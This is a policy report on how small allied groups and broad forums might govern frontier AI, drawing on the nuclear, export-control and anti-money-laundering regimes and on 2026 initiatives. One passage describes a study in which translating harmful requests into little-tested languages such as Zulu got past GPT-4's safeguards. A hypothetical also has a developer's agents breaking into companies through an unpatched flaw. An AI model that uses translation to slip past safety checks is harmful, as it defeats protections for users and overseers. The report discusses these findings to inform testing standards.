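Countries outside the small groups may hear about a software flaw only when the software's maker publishes a fix. Attackers can then compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, and use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. AI can speed up this comparison. An allied agency that heard about the flaw a week earlier has had time to find its vulnerable systems and call in staff. An agency outside the group, in Accra for example, can start only when the fix is published, which is also when the attackers start.

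Excluded states such as Ghana are also among the last to get the most capable defensive models. Even close American allies had to argue for access in 2026, and Ghana has no seat in the G7 where it could make its case. Its defenders can download open models instead, as Hugging Face did in July when it turned to a Chinese one. But a government that relies on such models may come to depend on Chinese developers for updates and advice. That would be awkward for allies that restrict their own models partly to stay ahead of China.

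Outsiders also have little influence over technical standards, and this can harm the members too. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages that few developers test, such as Zulu, and found that this often got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Newer models may resist this better. But a standard written by five English-speaking governments could easily require thorough tests in English and hardly any in Zulu, and an attacker anywhere could exploit that gap with a translation program. South African officials would have an obvious reason to raise the problem if they were included.

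#### Can a small group protect them anyway?

Supporters of closed groups can reply that countries outside them still benefit from the groups' work. When Apple or Microsoft uses a restricted model to find and repair a flaw, customers in Ghana receive the same repair as customers in Canada. If allied governments persuade a developer to strengthen its safeguards, the developer will usually do so for users everywhere. The Five Eyes agencies also made their June warning public. For a country with few specialists, these benefits may be more useful than attending a summit.

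The protection is uneven, though. Allied agencies and American companies will look first at the software they use. A tax system that a local firm wrote for one African government may never get the same attention, and an attacker with a capable model can search it for flaws just as easily. Software that its maker no longer supports is another gap, and poorer organisations often can't afford to replace it.

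Members of a closed group may also prefer to keep a flaw secret so that their own spies can use it. The US National Security Agency did this with a flaw in Microsoft's Windows, until someone stole its attack tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool a month later. In May attackers used it to spread the WannaCry program, which locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals in Britain, a member of the Five Eyes, had to cancel thousands of appointments. Many organisations inside and outside the alliance had not installed Microsoft's fix.

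## What did earlier small security groups achieve?

No closed group has worked on frontier AI long enough for anyone to judge its results, but some older security arrangements have records going back decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Western export-control committee CoCom and the Financial Action Task Force all began with a bargain among a few governments and then affected countries that had no part in it. The Soviet Union was involved in the two nuclear arrangements from the start.

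### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections of their civil nuclear sites. Five states that already had weapons could keep them, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American think tank, explained that the terms were uneven because nobody could force the nuclear powers to disarm or the other states to give up the right to build weapons. The rules therefore had to offer the other states something while tolerating the existing arsenals for a time.

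The United States and the Soviet Union settled the core of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves. They jointly chaired a disarmament committee in Geneva, but disagreed for years about whether West Germany might share control of nuclear weapons through NATO. In August 1967 they gave the committee identical drafts, with the article on inspections left blank because they had not agreed on it. Other countries then bargained for additions. Mexico, for example, pressed for stronger clauses on peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament talks. In June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed the text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. France and India abstained and stayed outside the treaty, but they could not block it because the Assembly did not require consensus.

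Almost every country has since joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2010, the Carnegie Endowment listed India, Israel and Pakistan as the exceptions. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has not joined either. North Korea joined, then withdrew and tested a nuclear weapon. More than 30 states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, and nine have them today.

These totals don't prove that the treaty worked, because many governments might have decided against nuclear weapons anyway. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argued that the superpowers colluded to coerce states that would not join or comply. They tested this argument on data about how the superpowers reacted to such states and concluded, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. In their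 theory, the superpowers were able to coerce a few states only because most others complied willingly, so they needed a treaty that offered every state some benefit.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti was less sure why the superpowers cooperated. In a set of reviews from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, he gave more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the nuclear balance that left each superpower vulnerable to the other. If he is right, a shared wish to stop other countries may not be enough to make rivals cooperate, and each must also believe that it can't escape the danger by getting further ahead. President Trump's remarks about not wanting to come second suggest that the US government doesn't yet believe this about AI.

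### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The test exposed a gap in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required inspections of exported nuclear equipment but did not cover technology such as designs and know-how. France, a major nuclear exporter, had not signed the treaty.

The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) uses American government papers to show that advisers offered Kissinger, then the US secretary of state, a choice between a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters and a large, well-publicised conference. He chose the discreet meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage. Seven governments met in London in April 1975: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom,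 the United States and West Germany.

The Soviet Union was a rival, but it could become a major exporter and had followed non-proliferation rules in its nuclear dealings. Kissinger's staff assumed that Moscow should be involved. France was harder to win over. French officials feared joining what other countries would call a "cartel" of nuclear haves, but Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France. Kissinger therefore promised the French that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential.

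France soon used its veto to block a Canadian proposal that exporters insist on "full-scope safeguards", which meant that a buyer had to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. France would accept inspections only of whatever the exporter had supplied, and the guidelines that the seven completed in November 1975 followed the French position. Under these guidelines, which were not legally binding, each government agreed to show restraint in selling sensitive technology and to require inspections for anything on a "trigger list" of nuclear goods.

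The group did not stay secret for long. Nonproarchive's *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023) describes a British embassy paper on a report by the Soviet news agency TASS. The TASS report was the first explicit mention of the group in the Soviet press, and it raised concerns about West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil and France's with South Africa. Including a rival therefore had a small drawback, since Moscow could use the subject to embarrass the other members.

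Seven more countries joined in 1976, from both sides of the Cold War. In 1978 the group let the International Atomic Energy Agency publish the guidelines, partly to calm fears in poorer countries about a secret cartel. Then it stopped meeting because its members could not agree on full-scope safeguards and other next steps. It resumed only after the Gulf War, when the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme became clear. The enlarged group then adopted the full-scope rule that seven members had failed to agree on in 1975, so the shock from Iraq evidently mattered more than the number of governments involved.

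The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, including China and Russia, according to Unbound Medicine's *Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*. Since 1993, a new member has had to accept its guidelines in full and get every existing member's consent, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's effect is hard to measure, because a sale that never happened leaves little evidence. George Vest, the American official who ran much of the diplomacy, judged that the first guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology itself. The guidelines also left out "dual-use" equipment, which has both civil and nuclear uses. In 1978–79 British officials discovered that the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer, was trying to buy electrical inverters for machines that enrich uranium, and the guidelines did not cover inverters.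 France did abandon the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in 1978, but the group deserves only part of the credit because the United States had pressed for that in separate talks.

The group's most disputed decision came in 2008, when it exempted India from the full-scope rule. The United States wanted to trade in civil nuclear technology with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not accept inspections of all its sites. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted but eventually gave way. Supporters argued that India would open more of its civil reactors to inspectors. The National Security Archive describes the exception as one that "haunts the nonproliferation regime", because India's own nuclear test had led to the group's creation. Small members may not dare to use their veto against the United States, but China has since held up India's application to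 join the group.

### What could CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement block?

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in January 1950. Belgium, Britain, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United States used it to coordinate controls on exports to communist countries. The founders were so secretive that they may never have written down their agreement, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. They had no treaty and no legal duty to follow the committee's decisions.

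CoCom began with a Consultative Group of ministers or their personal representatives, which was supposed to set policy but soon stopped operating. Mid-ranking diplomats and technical specialists did the work instead, in continuous session in Paris. They kept lists of controlled goods and met weekly to consider requests for exceptions, which required unanimous approval. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 149 by 1976.

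American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while western Europe's total trade with the East was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, but European governments stayed in CoCom. Secrecy seems to have helped. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because members would have to defend the embargo in their parliaments.

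Members rarely used their veto. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests for exceptions and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. The system may still have been strict, because companies had little reason to request exceptions they knew would be refused. But governments also kept awkward cases away from the committee and settled them privately. A member could override a refusal in its national interest, but this had happened only about 12 times in 30 years.

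The number of refusals doesn't show how far CoCom slowed the Soviet armed forces, because one sale that evaded the rules could undo the effect of many refusals. In the early 1980s, companies in two member countries, a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan and a Norwegian firm, sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controls that American officials believed helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Sweden and Switzerland, which were not members, cooperated informally but could still supply some of the same goods.

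CoCom had 17 members when it ended in March 1994. They had already started to negotiate a successor, partly to remove obstacles to Russia's access to advanced technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Russia became a founding member of that successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in 1996. It now has 42 members, not including China. A diplomatic source told The Star that China had never applied (*Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2026).

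| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Communist states | No named country |
| Can one member block a new item on the list? | Yes | Yes |
| Can one member block another's sale of a listed item? | Yes, unless the seller overrides it | No |
| Can the other members expel one that obstructs them? | No known procedure | No, since the member itself would have to agree |

Wassenaar members could therefore no longer block one another's sales, but they could still block new controls. Losing the power to block sales mattered in the 1990s, when the United States refused nearly half of the licence applications for machine tools going to China while European governments approved almost all of theirs. These figures come from *Wassenaar Failure*, an opinion piece in American Machinist, a trade magazine for the companies that lost the business.

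The power to block new controls became a bigger problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia blocked all significant additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's list in 2023 and 2024, including quantum computers and metal 3D-printing equipment, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech*. The arrangement still works for less contentious goods. In December 2025, its members updated the entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*.

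Other members responded to the Russian vetoes by putting blocked items on their own lists. By late 2024, the United States had accepted eleven countries' controls on certain new technologies as equivalent to its own, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. In September 2025 the European Commission added advanced computing circuits, chip-making equipment and quantum technology to the EU's list, as WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reported. Russia can't veto these controls, but exporters now have to follow several national lists, and a buyer can look for the country with the weakest one.

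### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 countries and the European Commission created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, together with Australia and seven smaller European states. They wrote 40 recommendations on how governments should stop criminals from laundering drug money, and later extended them to the financing of terrorism. For the first decade, members mainly reviewed one another. In 2000 they published a blacklist of 15 non-member jurisdictions that they considered uncooperative, including Russia.

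The jurisdictions on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) blacklist had not helped write the rules and had no vote on the list. Hülsse (2008), in *Even clubs can’t do without legitimacy*, found that the blacklist had greatly improved compliance, but that FATF soon suspended it because critics attacked it as illegitimate. He argued that a club can push outsiders into formal compliance, but that they will apply the rules in practice only if they regard them as legitimate.

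FATF later admitted some of the countries it had excluded, including Russia in 2003 and China in 2007. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (Morris, Howell and de Koker, 2024) reports that by 2024 FATF had 37 member jurisdictions and more than 200 had committed to its standards. Many of the non-members belong to one of nine regional bodies, which give them some part in the reviews. FATF also resumed listing countries, under a more detailed procedure that applies to members too. It has put South Africa and Turkey, both members, on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.

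The United States doesn't seem to control which countries FATF puts on its grey list. At least 18 official US allies have appeared on it, according to a Lawfare review of research by the political scientist Julia Morse. FATF also suspended Russia's membership in 2023, which Wassenaar's rules don't allow its members to do.

#### Does listing hurt?

The grey list doesn't require banks to stop dealing with a country. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse argued that banks and investors enforce the list anyway, because they treat a listing as a sign of risk and may restrict the country's access to capital. She estimated that listing reduced cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of international lending, by about 14%. That would be larger than the median fall during the 2007–09 financial crisis, which was about 10%.

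The estimate depends heavily on which countries are in the sample. It uses 656 quarterly observations, because most of the listed countries lacked data on inflation, debt and other influences. Leaving out those influences increases the sample to 2,680 observations and shrinks the estimated fall to about 2%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Banks also have better information than the grey list, since specialist companies sell them risk profiles of individual customers.

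Researchers using newer methods have again found an effect. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, reported a large and statistically significant fall in money flowing into listed countries. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, used machine learning to choose which other economic influences to allow for, and separately looked for a sudden change at the date of publication. They found that inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of a country's quarterly output, or $130–260 million for a country that produces $10 billion a quarter. Countries recovered only 40–70% of the loss after leaving the list.

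The damage was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Lagarda and Verastegui also cautioned that their results don't show whether listing reduces money laundering. A country can escape the list by passing the required laws without enforcing them. Together, the studies suggest that listing probably does some financial harm, but fear of that harm may explain as much of the compliance as the harm itself. Countries also had a strong reason to pass the laws before the evidence was clear, because waiting could have been expensive.

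### What do the cases share?

| Arrangement | First participants | Rival involved from the start? | What members could withhold | Later reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States and Soviet Union, then an 18-nation committee | Yes | Civil nuclear help, military protection | Nearly all states |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 exporters | Yes | Nuclear materials, equipment and know-how | 48 members |
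| CoCom | 7 Western states | No | Advanced machines and computers | 17 members |
| FATF | G7, European Commission and 8 others | No | Access to the main financial centres | Over 200 jurisdictions committed |

In every case the first participants controlled something that other countries wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. This gave outsiders a reason to accept rules they had not written. The participants included a rival from the start when it could supply the same thing. A Soviet reactor would have been as useful to a buyer as an American one, so a nuclear suppliers' group without the Soviet Union would have left buyers with a major alternative source. CoCom excluded the Soviet Union because its members wanted to restrict what the Soviet Union could buy.

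China is the main target of American controls on advanced AI chips, and a group like CoCom makes sense for that purpose. But Chinese developers also publish capable models that anyone can download, so an agreement to withhold dangerous models would be incomplete without them. The historical pattern suggests that one group can't easily both restrict China's access to chips and secure its developers' cooperation on models.

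All four arrangements also grew, mostly after their core rules were in place. Newcomers to the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to accept the founders' rules, which broadly fits the theory of starting small and widening later. Wassenaar shows a risk of that approach, because its founders admitted Russia when relations were good and created no way to remove it when relations worsened.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

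Nuclear exporters had a lasting advantage over their customers, because a country that bought a reactor still needed fuel and parts and could not simply copy the reactor. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, though, the developer has nothing left to withhold. Companies that run a model on their own computers and sell access to it keep more control, as the American ban on foreign access showed in June. Advanced chips are most like the older goods, because they are physical and few companies can make them. A chip agreement would still depend on including the main suppliers. Taiwan and the Netherlands were missing when Pax Silica's members signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, as Sweden and Switzerland had been missing from CoCom.

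Private companies hold much of the knowledge about AI, but earlier security groups also had to deal with private companies. In 1975 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger about the "crass business interests" that pushed nuclear exports. FATF depends almost entirely on private banks to check customers and report suspicious payments, and governments could ask data centres to do something similar. The larger difference is that the governments that founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group had their own nuclear scientists, whereas governments today rely on AI developers for many of the test results they need to write sensible rules.

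AI also moves much faster. Even with only seven governments, the nuclear suppliers took 18 months after India's test to agree on their first guidelines. Adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years, according to CSIS. Anthropic, by comparison, released a successor to its Mythos preview after about two months. If rival developers can reproduce a new capability within a year, a control that takes three years to agree would arrive two years too late to keep that capability scarce. CoCom's specialists met every week, which is closer to the pace AI would require than the Five Country ministers' annual meetings. But CoCom often missed its own deadlines, mostly because American agencies took so long to review each case.

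Finally, India's test was unmistakable to every government, whereas nobody may notice when a model first becomes able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The July break-in at Hugging Face was more visible, but the companies involved still needed days to work out what had happened.

### The groups that nobody studies

Historians and political scientists mostly study security groups that lasted, and short-lived groups leave few documents. If many short-lived groups also controlled a scarce good and planned to add members later, those features would explain much less about success than the four successful groups suggest. Even the Nuclear Suppliers Group would have looked like a failure in 1985, when it had not met for seven years.

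A failed attempt by the European Commission offers a useful comparison with FATF. In February 2019 the Commission published its own money-laundering list of 23 countries and territories, including Saudi Arabia and four US territories. European banks would have had to make extra checks on payments involving them. The United States and Saudi Arabia protested, and about three weeks later the EU's member governments unanimously rejected the list. They objected that the Commission had not used a transparent process or respected the listed countries' right to be heard. Lawfare drew on Morse's study of the episode to argue that FATF had expertise and legitimacy the Commission could not match.

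The Commission's list would have applied across one of the world's largest financial markets, so it had a chokepoint at least as strong as those of many successful groups. An allied list of dangerous AI models could meet the same resistance if the countries whose companies appeared on it, probably including the United States, had no chance to respond.

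## Can small groups and broad forums be combined?

Governments tend to resist lists or rules they had no part in writing, as the European Commission found in 2019. In the autumn of 2026, several leaders looked for arrangements that could start small without staying closed. A few states can draft a text and then open it to others, several bodies can divide the work by task, or a permanent technical body can report to both allied ministers and a broad forum such as the United Nations. Governments opened a text to others twice that autumn and have the beginnings of a technical body, but they have hardly planned how to divide the work.

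### Draft first, then let others join

In an open coalition, a few governments agree on a text and invite others to sign it unchanged. The founders have to decide what newcomers must do before joining. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, requires them to accept its guidelines in full.

The founders also need to decide how the text can be amended. If every signatory must consent, each newcomer can veto any change. A group that plans to add stricter rules later should therefore agree early that a majority can adopt them, or that willing members can adopt them without the rest.

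#### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in New York on 21 September 2026. They had gathered some of the support by text message. Støre said Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took ten minutes to reply that Canada would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

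The leaders made three requests, set out in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
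- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

They addressed the request for mandatory testing to companies, although only governments can make a test mandatory.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. This was the 20-country statement that the Canadian press described the next day. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, immediately welcomed the statement and repeated its call for an institution.

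The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the first list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Reporter.gr noted that many analysts doubted a standard-setting body could achieve much without the United States and China.

Australia's prime minister signed a request for a new international institution only four weeks after his home affairs minister hosted the Five Country Ministerial in Sydney. The five ministers' communiqué did not mention international rules for AI. His signature is further evidence that this omission did not reflect what all five governments wanted.

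Support grew to 30 countries by 22 October, according to Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026). On 28 October, leaders from 31 countries met online to discuss safety and oversight of frontier models, common standards, information sharing about risks, and cooperation with the UN. Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, proposed that countries recognise one another's safety evaluations and write voluntary guidelines for critical areas.

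The leaders did not decide what kind of institution they wanted. The Romanian newspaper Cotidianul reports that experts from interested countries will study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. This is a sensible next step, but it postpones difficult decisions about who would pay for an institution, who could inspect a developer, and whether China and the United States would have to join before it started work.

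#### The Paris declaration

President Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Companies signed this text alongside governments, whereas only political leaders had signed the Finnish-Norwegian one. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Around 50 people joined by video, including the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

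It is less clear which governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada and Stanciuc list six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and leaves out Sakana AI. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, according to Libnanews (2026), so Dutch officials may have copied a list of participants. The three governments may instead have signed later, since the text stayed open for signature. The list of six is safer because more sources support it.

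The wording also varies between copies. In the Dutch copy and the French presidency's own (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026), the signatories want immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy omits "verification". This may be a clerical mistake, but an open coalition needs somebody to keep the official text and list of signatories, or signatories can later disagree about what they accepted.

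The promises also differ in strength. The table separates what the signatories "commit" or "agree" to do from what they only "recognize" or "acknowledge" as important.

| Who | Firmer promises | Softer ones |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | A common framework for evaluation and risk management; publication of non-sensitive test findings in a standard format; compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; information sharing in general | A shared classification of incidents; timely information on serious incidents and early warning signs |
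| Governments | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage abroad |
| Developers | Disclosure of capabilities, limits and known risks; ways to shut down models within their control; clear internal responsibility for safety | Continuous risk management; action against the removal of safeguards from open models |

Developers agreed that their shutdown mechanisms would work during training and internal use as well as after release, which would cover accidents like the one in July. They made a weaker promise to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a phrase a company could use to refuse almost any particular test.

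The wording on early warning signs also fits the July case, since a company that shared such signs might get help interpreting them. But the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would be useful and how much it should cover.

The declaration sets no timetable, sanctions or shared limits on risk. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacked effective enforcement. Its easiest promise to check is the public repository of test methods and findings, because anyone will be able to see whether it is still empty in a year.

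### Divide the work by task

Governments can also leave the existing forums as they are and give each one the tasks that suit its membership. For example, a US developer might find that its agents have broken into companies in several countries through an unpatched software flaw. The developer would tell the US government, which would send the technical details to allied cyber agencies over a secure channel. If the agents had reached Chinese networks, Washington would also alert Beijing through the channel between them. Once the software's maker had released a patch, the US government would file a standard report with a UN body, where scientists could compare the incident with others elsewhere.

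This arrangement lets rivals hear about an accident without learning everything that allies tell one another. But it works only if each body passes the information on to the next. Someone must decide when the UN report is due, what to remove from it, and who warns countries outside the smaller groups. Otherwise each body may assume that another has passed on the warning. No allied group has publicly promised to send the United Nations such reports.

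The UN Security Council's debate in September showed how hard it is to divide responsibilities between international bodies. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal essay by a former OECD official and G20 negotiator, reports that many members said the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies. She objected that the Council's mandate had kept it from discussing jobs, inequality and other harms, and that nobody was in charge of the whole subject. Dividing the work does make it easy for all the bodies involved to overlook such problems, but the Council would probably have said less about security if it had tried to cover everything.

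Britain and Norway have taken a small step towards connecting the forums. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, agreed on 12 November, they planned to share methods for testing advanced AI and to use their national cyber security agencies for related work. So far they have promised only to explore how British and Norwegian initiatives could support cooperation in multilateral forums. Norway leads the Call for Control with Finland, and Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, so the two could take a proposal from one forum to the other.

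### A technical body that serves both

A permanent technical body would test models or check other people's tests, then report to two audiences. Allied ministers might receive a full report, including the prompts that defeated a model's safeguards. The broad forum would receive the conclusion, the general method and the testers' confidence, without instructions that an attacker could use. Both audiences would then start from the same findings, even if they disagreed about what to do.

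Members of the broad forum would have to trust a summary of evidence they couldn't see. To make that easier, the body could employ scientists from countries outside the alliance and let a few of them read the full reports under strict secrecy rules. If allied governments provide all of the body's funding, other states will suspect that it examines Chinese models more closely than American ones.

The closest existing example of such a combination is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government institutes that test AI. It grew out of a plan that leaders announced in Seoul in 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November under an earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United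 States, but not China. In October 2026 Turkey proposed opening the network to every willing country, which suggests that membership was still limited.

Members have run joint tests to find out whether different institutes get the same result from the same model. They began in 2024 with Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, so nobody had to share access to a secret model. In 2025 they tested two other downloadable models in ten languages, including Swahili and Farsi. Safeguards tended to work slightly less well outside English, and automatic graders sometimes disagreed with human ones. Later that year they tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and skill at cyberattacks. Seemingly minor choices, such as how many attempts an agent gets, could change its score.

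If members settle such choices together, Turkey's idea of mutual recognition could work. A developer could take one thorough test instead of 30 similar ones, and a country without a testing institute could rely on another country's results. But developers would have an incentive to choose the most lenient tester, so countries would need to inspect one another's institutes as well as exchange results.

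The network has no legal power over developers or its own members. It can't order a company to hand over a model, stop a release or publish a member's secret findings. Its member institutes also have very different resources. The American one, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British one gets, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report. If the country with the most leading developers spends so little on testing their models, other members will have to do more of the work and will need American companies' cooperation.

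In Paris, the signatories recognised that the network could help make methods and results comparable and available in more regions. They did not give it money, staff or a duty to report to anyone, and no political body oversees its technical work.

### Canada's technology stability board

Carney proposed one in September, when he told Bloomberg that "a technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would make sense, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018.

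The Financial Stability Board (2026) says it brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including China and Russia, along with international organisations. The G7 created its predecessor in 1999, and the G20 enlarged and strengthened that body in 2009, after the financial crisis. Members look for dangers to the financial system, agree by consensus on how to respond, and ask specialist committees to write detailed standards. Each country then puts the standards into its own laws. Members also review one another's progress and publish the results.

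The Financial Stability Board's charter creates no legal obligations, but the board's decisions can still have an effect because national regulators have legal power over banks. Each year, for example, the board publishes a list of banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system, and regulators require those banks to hold extra capital. In a crisis, though, a government may ignore the plan that regulators have prepared for a bank's failure. When Credit Suisse, one of the listed banks, was close to collapse in March 2023, Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS instead of using that plan.

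| Feature of the Financial Stability Board | Possible version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finance ministries, central banks and regulators are members | Technology ministries and testing institutes | Many countries have no testing institute |
| A list of banks that could endanger the system | A list of models or developers that need stricter tests | The list could be out of date within months |
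| National regulators supervise the banks | National institutes test models | Many can't compel a developer to cooperate |
| Members review one another in public | Published reviews of how countries oversee developers | Some of the evidence is secret |
| Rivals take part | China joins as well as the allies | China and the United States would both have to agree |

Legal power is the most serious problem. The Financial Stability Board can leave bank inspections to its members, which have the power to carry them out. But Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants his board to test models before release, according to Narcity, which would make it more like an international testing laboratory than a committee of national regulators. Canada will need to explain why developers would submit their models to such a laboratory, unless it chooses a committee, in which case most members will first need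 stronger powers at home.

A similar idea came up in June, when AI executives had lunch with G7 leaders at Evian. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that they discussed a suggestion by OpenAI's Sam Altman for an international forum, possibly led by the United States, that would set standards for advanced models. American leadership would make the forum far more useful to allies who want access to American models, but it would also make it harder to persuade China that the standards were neutral.

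The Trump administration's work with the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggests that it doesn't object to every international body that deals with AI. In June, the FSB asked for comments on 12 proposed practices to help financial institutions adopt AI responsibly. In *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve (2026) said she wanted to finish them that year as a product of the American G20 presidency. But the practices are advice for financial institutions and place no limits on AI developers. In August, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, urged governments to support the safe release of frontier models, and the FSB said it was considering what it could do within its mandate.

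Canada's proposal has made little progress since Solomon raised it with the G7 in September. On 3 December, days after an attack on a Canadian government export control system affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, he told reporters that "we need to set something up very quickly". But he did not answer directly when asked whether the board would definitely go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). There is still no public membership list, budget or draft charter.

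### Would states just pick the easiest forum?

If all these proposals succeed, governments will have several overlapping bodies to choose from. *Contested Multilateralism* (Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, 2014) describes how dissatisfied states use one international institution to challenge the rules of another. They can move an issue to an existing body that suits them better, or create a competitor. In 2009, for example, Germany and other supporters of renewable energy helped to found the International Renewable Energy Agency because they thought the older International Energy Agency neglected the subject.

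A government that dislikes strict AI testing could favour whichever body asks for the least, without having to leave the stricter one. Several G20 members backed both the Call for Control and the American-led Carolina Principles, so they can cite either text when a developer asks what they expect.

But states sometimes switch forums to get stricter rules. In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States and other rich countries moved much of the negotiation over patents and copyright from a UN agency to trade talks because they wanted stricter rules backed by trade penalties. A choice of forums therefore helps governments with the power to move an issue, and small countries often have to follow.

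In *Fragmentation and the Future*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of environmental, trade and security agreements to compare one central AI institution with many separate ones. A central institution would have more political weight, could discourage states from seeking out the easiest forum, and would spare poorer countries the cost of attending many meetings. But it might be slow to adapt, and would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They warned that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation, because governments might be stuck with it.

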